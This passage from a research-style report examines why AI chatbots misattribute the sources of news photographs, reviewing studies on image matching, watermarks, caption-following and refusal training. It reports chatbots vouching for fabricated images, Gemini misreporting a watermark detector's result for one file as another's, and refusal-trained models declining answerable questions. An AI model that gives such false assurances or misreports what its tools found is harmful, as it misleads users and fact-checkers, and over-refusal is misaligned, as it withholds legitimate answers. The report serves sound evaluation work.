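| DeepSeek-VL | 66% → 80% | 79% → 62% | 70% → 72% |

The reference pictures helped every model with people but made every model worse at places. A person's face looks much the same in different photographs, but two photographs of a city may have nothing in common. A news photograph might show a side street in Hannover while the reference picture shows a landmark on the other side of town. Searching by name can also return the wrong pictures, as when a Google image search for "Liverpool" returned the football club instead of the city. Results for events were mixed on this dataset, but all four models improved on a second dataset, of German news.

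Matching a face identifies the person in a photograph, but that is only part of finding the photograph's source. Reference pictures might have helped the chatbots that mistook Pope Leo for Francis, but they wouldn't have shown who took the photograph or when. The accuracy figures also combine false matches with missed ones, so they don't show how often a model took a look-alike for the real person.

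Tahmasebi and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to that question. They replaced the names in an article with false ones and checked whether a model gave the highest score to an original name. When the replacements were randomly chosen people, InstructBLIP and LLaVA both succeeded 86% of the time. When the replacements had the same nationality and gender as the originals, the rates fell to 79% and 78% respectively. The rate for an older system that used face recognition fell only from 94% to 93%. This suggests that a specialised tool may be better than a general model at telling similar people apart, although people of the same nationality and gender don't necessarily look alike.

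The general models did better on events. The older system relied on a classifier trained to recognise types of event. Its success rate fell from 92% to 75% when the false event was the same type as the real one, while LLaVA's fell only from 97% to 94%.

### Telling a copy from a near match

Reverse image searches return similar photographs as well as copies. If a system finds a copy in AFP's archive, the archive's caption applies to the image, but the caption of a similar photograph may describe an event on another continent. That caption can be especially misleading because it is often a true and complete description of the photograph it was written for. A model that repeats it will give a real photographer and date, with a link to a reputable page.

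A copy can be smaller than the original, cropped or compressed, but its contents keep the same relative positions. If someone has only resized and cropped a photograph, a single rule relates every point (x, y) in the original to a point (x′, y′) in the copy:

x′ = s·x + a and y′ = s·y + b

Here s is the change in size, and a and b depend on the cropping. Two pairs of matching points determine all three numbers, and every further pair can be used to check the match. Suppose someone trims 100 pixels from the left of a photograph and halves its size. A fingertip at (600, 400) moves to (250, 200), and a door handle at (1000, 300) moves to (450, 150). A shirt button at (800, 500) should then be at (350, 250). If it is 40 pixels away from there, the pictures are probably separate photographs, or someone has edited one of them. A mirrored copy, or a photograph of a screen taken at an angle, needs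 a more complicated rule, but the check works the same way.

Another photograph of the same scene, such as the Associated Press's other picture of the girl at the Gaza kitchen, won't pass this test but can still help. Photographs of one scene should share incidental details, such as a stain on a shirt, a crack in a wall or the faces of bystanders, while a look-alike shares only the kinds of things shown, such as a thin child, a crowd and a truck. Matching details would place the girl in Gaza even if they didn't identify who took the picture being checked.

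Models can give too much weight to one shared feature. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a test by Bellingcat that included a photograph of a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right, but many relied on the Ferris wheel and named a different Dutch seaside town. Comparing the two seafronts would probably have shown the mistake, since the hotels would not match.

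Even when a search finds a true copy, the page may describe it wrongly. The page's date can still help, because a photograph published before an event can't show it. According to Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march*, social media users attributed one picture of a crowd both to the London march of 16 May 2026 and to a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The picture had been online since at least February, which ruled out both events.

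Finding a copy from 2018 would have proved that the Dawwas photograph didn't show Gaza in 2025, but finding no older copies didn't prove that it did. The search engine might have missed an older copy, or the photograph might have been old but previously unpublished.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

Some checks, such as reading a file's metadata, don't depend on resemblance. Cameras often store the date there, and sometimes the location. But anyone can edit ordinary metadata, and most social media platforms remove it from uploaded pictures, as Tonglet and colleagues note in the 5Pils study.

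Signed metadata makes undetected changes much harder. Under C2PA, the main standard, a camera or program computes a short code called a hash from the image and adds statements about how and when the file was made. It signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the image, the hashes will differ. The signature shows who vouched for the statements, but not whether they are true. It is useless if the metadata is lost, as it is in a screenshot.

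A watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID adds a pattern to AI-generated pictures that people can't see but a detector can find. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports on a fake photograph of US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital in the summer of 2026. People had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms, but the watermark survived and exposed the fake.

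A chatbot can use a watermark only if it checks for one. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a picture that went viral in the Philippines and seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Users asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, whether the picture was real, and it said yes. AFP traced the picture to a web developer, who said he had made it with Google's own image generator, Nano Banana. Gemini and Copilot also accepted as real a Gemini-made picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir.

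A model has no memory of the pictures people make with it or with related systems, so Google's chatbots had no special ability to recognise Google's fakes. Google adds a SynthID watermark to pictures from its Gemini models, so the picture of Co should have had one. It is unclear from AFP's report whether AI Mode checked for it. If AI Mode relied only on appearance, it would have had little evidence that the picture was fake, because it looked real enough to fool many people.

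A chatbot can misreport the result of a working detector. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that Gemini sometimes gave contradictory answers about the watermark in a single video. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes the site's tests, which used an AI-generated picture of a robot, a real photograph of a man, and a video of each. In four separate chats, the staff uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one, in different orders, and asked whether each had a watermark. Gemini always repeated the first file's result for the second, even when the first was a picture and the second a video.

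Gemini assigned one file's origin to another, which is a kind of provenance misattribution. Resemblance wasn't the cause, since nobody would confuse the man with the robot. Schenk suspects the fault lay between the detector and the chatbot's answer. Google had fixed it by 16 July.

### What the tools of late 2026 can show

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. The free website checks images, video and audio for SynthID watermarks and covers tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that Google has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. OpenAI has its own page that checks for SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata. Meta runs a checker for images from its own generator, but Reuters found in July that it missed some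 that had been cropped.

A positive result from Google's detector means that a participating tool either made or edited the file, but doesn't show which. The difference matters for provenance because a news photograph sharpened with AI still has a photographer, a place and a date, while a generated picture of the same scene has none of these in the usual sense.

Positive results can also be questionable. Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. The denials aren't proof, and somebody may have used an AI editing feature without realising it, but the update suggests that at least some of the results were a problem.

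A negative result shows even less. The picture may be a real photograph, may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or may have lost its watermark. Suppose half of 100 suspicious pictures are AI-generated, 60% of those have a readable watermark, and the detector never raises a false alarm. It will flag 30 pictures and leave 70 unflagged, of which 20 (29%) are AI-generated. If only 20% of the AI-generated pictures have a readable watermark, 40 of the 90 unflagged pictures (44%) are AI-generated, which is close to the original 50%.

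Other detectors judge unmarked pictures and videos by their appearance, so resemblance can mislead them too. NewsGuard reports that the detector Hive gave a 96.9% probability that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café was AI-generated. Social media users took this result as proof that he was dead. Someone seems to have applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background. Other pictures and videos from the same café confirmed that the video was authentic.

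Even a perfect detector of AI images couldn't have corrected Grok's answer about Mariam Dawwas. Al-Qattaa's photograph and Hicks's are both real, so both should pass, and the detector can't determine whether a real photograph comes from Gaza or Yemen. Signed metadata from al-Qattaa's camera or from AFP could have shown where the photograph came from, if the metadata had survived the upload to X.

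## Do models use the evidence they are given?

Finding AFP's page about the Dawwas photograph would have helped Grok only if it had then used the page. Chatbots sometimes reject correct information they have been given. A post correctly placed the girl at the kitchen in Gaza, but Grok's reply placed her in Iraq. Google's summary of the Goa beach video made the opposite mistake and repeated a false caption. Researchers have reproduced both faults in controlled experiments, mostly with paintings, landmarks and everyday objects. These experiments measure something related to provenance misattribution, but only one of those described below involves identifying where photographs were taken.

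### False texts about familiar subjects

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) tested what models do when a supplied text contradicts something they learned in training. Each prompt began with a few statements about a celebrity, building or artwork. One statement was false, such as one naming the wrong artist for a painting. The prompt then asked about the false detail, identifying the subject by either name or picture. The statements always used the subject's name, so only the question differed between the two conditions.

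The full collection has 37,970 combinations of a subject and a false statement. For each of seven open-weight models, the researchers kept only the cases where the model could name the subject from its picture and recall the true fact without any false text. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this left 228 of 9,442 questions about artists, so the results apply to works that the model knew well.

When asked who made a work, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from its parametric memory 3.95% of the time if the question named the work and 52.19% if the question showed an image of it. The table gives the percentage of answers from memory for questions about artists and about the countries where buildings stand.

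| Model | Artist, named | Artist, shown | Country, named | Country, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.95 | 52.19 | 21.81 | 34.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24.24 | 63.64 | 80.88 | 83.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.52 | 24.45 | 35.17 | 55.51 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.93 | 74.54 | 88.76 | 98.88 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.40 | 84.73 | 91.11 | 98.33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.56 | 37.41 | 2.23 | 83.04 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.10 | 6.67 | 3.59 | 2.94 |

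Gemma-3-27B is the exception. It seldom answered from memory in either condition, and for artists it did so less often when it was shown the work. Size alone can't explain this, because the larger Qwen and Ministral models still relied more on memory for pictures.

How often models answered from memory also depended on the kind of fact. For celebrities' birth years, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so only 2.11% of the time in both conditions. A model might therefore stick with the photographer it remembers while accepting a false date from the same page.

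### Why a picture protects a memory

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to the time a model takes to identify a picture. Attention carries information between positions in the prompt, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately and supply much of the model's factual memory. When the question names a painting, attention can quickly connect that name with the same name in the false text, which suppresses the MLPs that would otherwise supply the real artist. When the question shows a picture instead, the model needs more layers to identify it, and the MLPs have already supplied the artist by the time attention can make the connection.

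To test this, the researchers measured how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other:

M = log P(memory answer) − log P(context answer)

If the model gives the remembered artist a probability of 0.6 and the artist in the text 0.2, M is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are swapped, M is about −1.1. The tests used the smallest model from each family.

They first switched off the MLPs at the positions of the name or picture, five layers at a time. For pictures, this moved M well towards the answer in the text. The effect was largest in the early layers of Qwen and Gemma and around layers 9 to 14 of Ministral. M changed much less for names, so these MLPs supported the memory answer mainly when the model was given a picture.

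That could simply mean that MLPs always contribute less for names. To check, the researchers stopped the positions holding the name from attending to the false text. M rose sharply towards the memory answer. Most of that rise disappeared when they also reset the MLPs' outputs to what they had been before they blocked this attention, so the false text had evidently been reducing the MLPs' contribution. Blocking attention to the false text had little effect for pictures, except in Gemma-3-27B, where it moved M towards memory for both names and pictures. That model seems able to suppress its memory in both cases, though the researchers don't establish why.

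In a third test, the researchers copied the activations for a picture from a late layer into the first layer, so the model started with a picture it had already identified. The rate of answers from memory fell close to the rate for names. With Ministral's last layers, however, the rate fell partly because more answers matched neither the memory nor the text.

These tests are good evidence that the text suppresses memory for names but mostly not for pictures. The role of timing is less clear. Venhoff and colleagues used late identification to explain why models fail to recall facts about pictures, whereas here it explains why recalled facts survive. Both explanations can be true if a picture can trigger a memory before the model links the picture to the written name. The filter also helps reconcile them, because it kept only pictures for which recall had succeeded.

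### Reasoning first, or adding a picture to the text

If models fail because they identify the subject too late, a model that first writes down what the picture shows should behave as if the question had named the subject. The researchers tested this with a prompt that asked for the subject's name, a short explanation and then the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that came from memory.

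| Model | Named | Shown | Named, with reasoning | Shown, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.4 | 35.6 | 15.3 | 42.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 | 31.7 | 15.2 | 31.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.1 | 62.0 | 2.5 | 33.1 |

Reasoning made Ministral follow the false text much more often, but the gap between named and shown subjects stayed at about 30 points. Gemma's gap narrowed only because it relied on memory more when subjects were named. Timing alone does not easily explain these results, because before answering, the model could read the name it had just written.

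Adding a picture to the supplied text had a clearer effect. For example, the text included a picture of the Eiffel Tower instead of its name, with the statement "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo." When the question showed the same picture, all three models answered from memory less often, at close to the rate for names. A different picture of the same subject reduced these answers less. When the question gave only a name, answers from memory became more common.

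Models are apparently most likely to use a text when it presents the subject in the same form as the question does. If that holds for news photographs, a chatbot should be more likely to use an AFP caption when it also receives AFP's copy of the picture than when it receives the caption alone. However, the experiment covered only celebrities and buildings, and every text it used was false.

### When memory is right

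Because the texts were false, a model that answered from memory gave the correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was therefore right about the artist roughly half the time when it saw the work, and almost never when it read the name. Someone who wants a chatbot to resist false captions would prefer the result with the image.

The study found that a picture can make a supplied text less influential, and this applies to provenance too. It doesn't show that models reject true texts. The models may have doubted some statements because they were implausible, and a true caption might have persuaded them. But implausibility can't explain the gap between the name and picture conditions, because both used the same statements.

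The researchers also discarded every picture that a model had misidentified, so these cases do not include a picture that a model mistook for a similar one. If Grok mistook Mariam Dawwas for Amal Hussain, a correct caption would not have matched its identification. Grok might then have dismissed the caption as irrelevant, or it might have corrected its mistake. Testing this would require pictures that a model confuses with better-known ones, paired with true captions.

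There is some evidence that models ignore correct text they are given. *V-Mem* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches an assistant's past conversations, including the pictures in them. The paper examines 21 wrong answers to questions with a picture attached. In all 21 cases, the system had retrieved a conversation containing the right answer. One conversation identified a building as Hagia Sophia, but the model answered "Blue Mosque", another large domed mosque in Istanbul.

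The model that answered in this case never received the picture. It had only a written description, which it relied on even though the conversation contained the correct evidence. The error resembles a confusion between similar images, but the confusion probably began when another step described the picture. Telling the model to treat the description as a guess lowered the average score on 468 such questions from 0.895 to 0.745, because the description was often right.

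### Misleading documents about visible things

*The Illusion of Grounding* examines the opposite fault, in which a model relies on false text. The questions are about things visible in the picture, such as the kind of animal, the colour of a bus or whether one object is on top of another. Each picture came with a short document, usually a caption containing the answer. The researchers made misleading versions by replacing the answer with a similar but wrong one.

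Four open-weight models answered 2,000 questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 500 of them. The last column shows how often a model that answered correctly when given the correct document switched to the false answer.

| Model | Accuracy, correct document | Accuracy, false document | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.8% | 60.2% | 34.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7% | 54% | 34.8% |
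| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2% | 44% | 47.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 93.9% | 32% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 92.5% | 24% | 71.4% |

Most of the wrong answers were copied from the document, but only the two LLaVA models followed it in most cases. Gemini and InternVL3 followed it about a third of the time.

False documents also lowered accuracy when the correct one was present. InternVL3's accuracy fell from 92.7% with the correct document alone to 81.2% with one false document added and 48.7% with 20. An image search that returns one page about the right photograph and many about similar ones could create the same problem.

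Models sometimes appeared to follow a document when they were only biased towards a particular answer. The researchers used paired questions to distinguish the two. In one question, the picture might show a cat and the document mention a dog, and in the other the reverse. A model that follows the document answers "dog" and then "cat", while a model biased towards "dog" gives that answer both times. LLaVA-1.6 followed the document in both questions for 40.9% of pairs and gave the same answer to both for 40.6%. The same method would work for provenance. If a model answers "Yemen" for a Gaza photograph with a Yemen caption, and again for a Yemen photograph with a Gaza caption, it is biased towards that answer.

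Following a document isn't always a mistake. If the picture and the document are independent evidence, and neither answer is more likely beforehand, their log-odds should add:

log-odds(both) = log-odds(picture) + log-odds(document)

Suppose the picture alone favours "bus" over "truck" by 9 to 1, and the document alone favours "truck" by 3 to 1. Together they favour "bus" by 3 to 1. The researchers measured each model's response to the picture and the document separately, then estimated how much weight it gave each when it had both. The document's weight relative to the picture's ranged from 0.68 for InternVL3 to 1.32 for the smaller LLaVA model, where 1 means equal weight.

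A close-up of a starving child might contain almost no evidence of whether it was taken in Gaza or Yemen. Even a model that weighed the image and caption perfectly would then accept almost any caption it considered reliable. If the caption was wrong, the model's mistake would be in judging it reliable.

The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, which was to ask each question with and without the document and compare the answers. When the document was false, reverting to the answer from the picture alone raised accuracy by 19 to 44 points. When the document was correct but the picture was heavily blurred, reverting lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points. Most photographs don't show who took them or when, so for those questions they are like the blurred pictures, and the safeguard would often discard a correct caption.

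*The Illusion of Grounding* also reports the comparison of COCO training and validation pictures mentioned earlier. LLaVA-style models train on the first group but not the second, so a difference might reveal an effect of having seen a picture before. For every model, the share of answers that followed the false document differed by no more than three points between the two groups. But only 83 of the 2,000 questions used validation pictures, and the 95% confidence intervals extended to seven points or more in both directions, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. The questions also didn't require any memory of the picture, so even a large sample would provide little evidence about remembered sources.

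### Why the two studies found opposite faults

The results partly agree, since most models in Paraselli and colleagues' study also gave few answers from memory when the question named a painting. The results differ for pictures, most likely because the models had to apply the text in different ways. A false statement about a named painting affects the answer only if the model connects the name with the picture, whereas a false caption describes the scene directly and contains an answer the model can copy without identifying anything.

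One study set the texts against facts that each model had already recalled correctly, while the other set them against details visible in the picture. The studies also used different models, and *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* told its models to use both the supplied information and their own knowledge.

Small changes in wording or procedure can greatly affect whether a model relies on a picture. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models pictures of strange scenes, each with a false sentence describing something more ordinary. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when Gemini had written the false sentences, but 68.0% on a subset of 100 pictures for which GPT-4o had written them. With the Gemini sentences, its score rose to 84.2% when it described the picture before seeing any text and a second step compared the description with the sentence. For another model, Kimi-K2.5,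 a firm instruction to trust the picture worked better than this procedure.

The style of persuasion also matters. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 920 questions that all of them had answered correctly. After one false message, average accuracy fell to 51.7%. GPT-4o got 26.4% right after mere insistence on the wrong answer, but at least 79.6% after an argument or an emotional appeal. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better after insistence (59.3%) than after a logical argument (10.5%).

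The order of the evidence can affect which evidence a model favours. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting passages, one as text and the other as an image of text. On one dataset, swapping the order of the passages changed which format eight of the models favoured. The researchers call such a preference "an artifact of the evaluation setup". Their images contained only writing, so the finding applies more directly to screenshots of captions than to photographs. Still, it is a reason not to expect a chatbot to treat every retrieved caption alike.

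### Captions that claim a place

*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the closest evidence on provenance. It tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, could locate street photographs from 30 cities. Each prompt included a true but imprecise hint of the form "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place 0.5 to 6 kilometres away. Gemini simply repeated X in 12.2% of its answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 42.3%.

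The effect depended on how much the photograph revealed. At some sites, the models usually failed to get within a kilometre of the true location without a hint. When X was less than three kilometres from the true location at these sites, the models in effect adopted the hint, and their typical answer was exactly as far off as X. At the other sites, their answers were usually closer to the truth than X was.

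Zhang and Wang also asked models whether a photograph had been taken within 150 metres of a named place. The models accepted 37.7% of the false claims, most of them with high stated confidence. Claude Opus 5 accepted 13.1%, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. When the researchers substituted a street photograph from another continent, the models accepted 5.0% of the claims. A caption that moves a recognisable street in Gaza to Yemen should therefore be easier to catch than one that is wrong by a few blocks, but a picture of a child in her mother's arms may contain no clues to where it was taken.

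Warning the models that the user might be mistaken made them repeat the hint less often, whether or not the photograph was informative. Accuracy improved by 3.9 points when the photograph was informative but did not reliably change otherwise, because distrusting a caption helps only if the model has something better to rely on.

More pages can provide that if they are independent. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of rumour detection, points out that retrieved pages may repeat the claim under investigation. Suppose a page is three times as likely to name Yemen when a photograph comes from there as when it doesn't. Three independent pages naming Yemen would multiply the odds that the photograph comes from there by 27, but three copies of one post would multiply them only by three.

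## Does training a model to decline help?

If a photograph doesn't show where it was taken and no reliable page identifies it, a model should abstain, which means saying that it can't determine the source. Researchers have trained models to abstain more often, mostly on questions about what a picture shows. Their experiments measure errors related to provenance misattribution, but not misattribution itself.

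### Why models rarely decline

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The Tow Center's test worked this way, because a refusal failed just as a wrong photographer did. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering beats declining only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

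Any guess is worth making if wrong answers carry no penalty, but with a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Standard training also rewards producing an answer, as Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. No*. *HumblePRM* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the rewards developers use in later training. These rewards usually depend only on the final decision, so a confident answer can earn one even if the image doesn't support it.

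The format of the request also matters. Models can evidently leave out the most specific part of an answer, but they seldom do when the format requires it. In their geolocation study, Zhang and Wang found that 43.6% of responses didn't name a building when the format made it optional, compared with 1.6% when the format required a city, an area and a building, with no "unknown" option.

### Coverage and risk

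Two numbers describe how a model balances answering and declining:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

If a chatbot receives 100 photographs, names a source for 60 and gets 15 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 25%. It could avoid every wrong answer by never answering, so a low risk means little unless the coverage is also known.

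The usual way to reduce false answers is to withhold those in which the model has least confidence, but this can also withhold many true ones. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) reports a test with 1,440 claims about whether an object was in a picture. The system could assert only 18% of the claims when at most 5% of its assertions were allowed to be false, and 40% when the limit was 20%. If half the claims were true, as the paper's word "balanced" suggests, the system asserted only about a third of the true ones under the 5% limit.

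The method also fails if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geographic data, notes that such a model can't avoid its errors by passing its least confident answers to a person. Zhang and Wang's models had this problem. When they wrongly confirmed that a photograph came from a named place, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 83.8% of the time.

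A model's confidence is less reliable when places look alike. *GeoSEAN* (2026) describes a system that identifies which Southeast Asian country a photograph comes from. Most of its correct answers had a confidence above 0.9, so 0.9 is a useful cut-off. But some wrong answers also scored that high, because several countries have similar roadsides, vegetation and vehicles. A model could likewise misattribute a visually similar image with enough confidence to pass a threshold.

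Models also do not reliably decline the right questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested them on spatial questions, some of which were unanswerable because something blocked the view. It measured what share of a model's refusals were on unanswerable questions, and what share of the unanswerable questions the model refused. No model exceeded 55% on both measures.

### Earlier refusal training

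VizWiz, a dataset from 2018, contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Some can't be answered because the photograph is too blurred or obscured. A later benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs solvable multiple-choice questions with unsolvable versions, in which the picture doesn't fit the question, the options don't fit the question, or the correct option is missing.

Refusal training began with text, and two methods from 2024, R-Tuning and "Idk" (for "I don't know"), taught language models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to images in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5-7B each question ten times and counted the question as known if at least seven answers were right. They then trained the model to answer the known questions and say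 "I don't know" to the others.

The 3,000 test questions asked for facts about things in pictures, and 60% of the answers counted as known to the model under this definition. Ordinary fine-tuning raised correct refusals from 1.8% to 32.7% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers by a quarter, from 45.8% to 34.4%. ORPO, which adds training on pairs of better and worse responses, kept correct answers at 45.9% but raised correct refusals only to 14.1%.

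Song and colleagues add the percentages of correct answers and justified "I don't know" responses to get a "truthful rate", which is higher for ordinary fine-tuning (67.1% against 60.0%). This counts both kinds of response equally, but a user who wanted to know where a picture came from would probably value a correct answer more.

They also argue that ORPO taught the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Their evidence is that the average log-probability per token the model gave to "I don't know" rose from −0.80 to −0.63 for unknown facts and from −0.88 to −0.76 for known ones. The gap widened from 0.08 to 0.13, so the model became somewhat more selective, but mostly it became more likely to refuse whether or not it knew the fact.

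An experiment on text models suggests that look-alike errors would be among the hardest to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers based on real associations from other false answers. After refusal training, models declined only 33% of the test questions that had produced association-based errors. Misattributing a photograph of a starving child to Yemen is this kind of error, because it draws on the real association between Yemen and famine.

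### Training with the wrong picture

The most detailed of these experiments concerns mirages, which are answers about missing or unrelated pictures. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* attributes mirages to the training objective and proposes a method called TIDE to correct it.

Imagine one model that uses the picture as well as possible and another that ignores it and makes the best use of the question. The difference between their average training losses is

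L(question only) − L(with picture) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the picture. H measures how uncertain the answer is, and I is the information the picture adds once the question is known. If a model can give the right answer a probability of 0.8 from the question alone and 0.9 with the picture, the picture reduces the loss on that example by only log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. If the probability is 0.1 from the question alone and still 0.9 with the picture, the reduction is about 2.2. Training therefore does little to make a model use pictures when it can predict the answers from the questions.

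Five models answered 4,751 questions without the pictures, and 46% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. This overstates how often the text gives away the answer, because five guesses at a multiple-choice question often include a right one. For open-ended questions, excluding yes-or-no ones, the figure was 17.5%.

The second part of the explanation is that ordinary training data doesn't include questions with missing or mismatched pictures, so the model isn't taught how to handle them. The researchers suggest that it responds as if it had been given the picture most likely to accompany the question.

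The first part doesn't fit provenance well. The question "Where is this from?" gives almost no clue to the answer, so a model that ignored the picture would do badly in training. The second part fits better. If nearly every training example with a question about a source also names the source, a model gets little practice at saying the source is unknown.

TIDE has two stages. The first trains only the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model. The training task is to match a question to the right one of five candidate sets of images. The wrong candidates include an image of the same kind as the right one, an unrelated image and the right images for two other questions.

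The second stage leaves the projector unchanged and trains a small set of added weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears in four versions, one with the right picture and three with a picture that can't support an answer. The table shows what the model was trained to do with each version and the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Picture | Trained response | Error measured | Before | After |
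|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right one | Answer | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Blank | Say that it is blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong one of the same kind | Decline | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Unrelated | Decline | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |

The researchers applied the same method to ten open-weight models, training some more than once, for 15 runs in all. They tested each on 1,000 questions it hadn't trained on, from areas such as medical scans, documents and video frames. Across the blank and wrong pictures, the mirage rate fell in every run, from a range of 45.0% to 88.2% before training to a range of 2.9% to 18.1% afterward.

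Four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point had false abstention rates ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. InternVL3-8B reached the lowest mirage rate of all in one run, but it declined 44.3% of the questions with the right picture, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Its mirage rate was low partly because it declined too many questions overall.

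The improvement looks solid. The team had used many of the test questions during earlier development, but mirage rates also fell in every run on the 288 questions it had never inspected. On a separate benchmark, MMStar, one trained Qwen model's mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. The AI judge that scored the answers tended to find more mirages than human judges did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

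### What the model has to see

The researchers retrained the second stage of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples to find out which ones mattered. These are the results on a separate group of 500 questions.

| Training examples | Mirages, all blank or wrong pictures | Mirages, wrong picture of the same kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
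| Right pictures only | 96.4% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank pictures | 61.1% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| All four versions | 6.1% | 17.0% | 22.2% |
| Right, blank and random wrong pictures | 5.8% | 16.2% | 24.0% |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 72.0% | 0.4% |

Training on only the right pictures more than doubled the mirage rate, which is good evidence that ordinary training encourages unsupported answers. Training on blank pictures taught the model to decline only blank pictures. The model learned to reject wrong pictures only when its training included some, but random ones worked as well as carefully chosen similar ones.

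The first stage seems to matter less. In the same run of this model, adding it left the mirage rate almost unchanged, at 6.0%, and raised false abstention to 29.2%. But on MMStar, the two stages together did slightly better than the second alone (5.2% against 7.3%).

The control in the last row of the table is the closest the study came to addressing provenance. The researchers kept the right picture but added questions they considered unanswerable from it, including who made the image and when and where it was taken, and trained the model to always decline them. The model mostly learned to recognise the wording. Given a blank or wrong picture, it still answered 95% to 100% of the time in seven of the ten subject areas. In the other three, which involved documents and text in pictures, the questions resembled the ones it had learned to decline, and it answered only 37% to 42% of the time.

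A chatbot trained this way might refuse every question about who took a picture, even when the picture has a legible credit in the corner. To avoid that, developers would need to ask the same question about pictures that show their source and pictures that don't, so that only the picture determines whether the model should answer.

### Wrong pictures of the same kind

After TIDE, most of the remaining errors were on wrong pictures of the same kind, such as a chest X-ray of a different patient. This condition had the highest mirage rate in all 15 runs and is the closest to a look-alike.

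It is unclear whether visual similarity itself makes the errors more common. The researchers sorted the wrong pictures of the same kind into three groups by how closely their embeddings matched those of the right ones. After the second stage of training, the mirage rate was 6.0% in the least similar group, 11.4% in the middle group and 35.9% in the most similar. But the most similar group consisted largely of X-rays, which all look alike and may be hard for other reasons. When the researchers compared pictures only within each subject area, the rates were 14.8%, 18.6% and 20.0%, and the difference between the first and last could easily be chance.

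A larger difference between this test and the Dawwas case is that the model in TIDE's examples can detect a mismatch between the question and the picture. A question about white structures that form an X makes no sense for a scan without them, but "Where is this from?" makes sense for any photograph. Grok was given the right picture and a sensible question, so if a look-alike caused its error, the mismatch was between the picture and Grok's memory. TIDE didn't train or test a model on that kind of mismatch, so its results don't show that its training would have prevented the answer "Yemen".

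Hasanov and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. They adjusted LLaVA-1.6's activations while it processed the question, without retraining it. The adjustment strengthened patterns linked to declining and weakened those linked to answering. On MM-UPD, this worked best when the picture or the options didn't fit the question, and less well when everything fitted but the correct option was missing. Grok's situation was similar if it relied on memory, which contained information about several plausible famines but not the right photograph.

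*HumblePRM* rewards a model separately for describing the scene accurately and for judging whether the description supports a conclusion, an approach that might suit provenance better. After this training, the model abstained considerably more often on ambiguous images and was about as accurate as before on clear ones. An accurate description of a thin girl in her mother's arms doesn't identify a country, so a model that checked whether the description supported a conclusion would have reason not to name one. It is unknown whether the training would carry over to questions about sources.

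### When to withhold an answer

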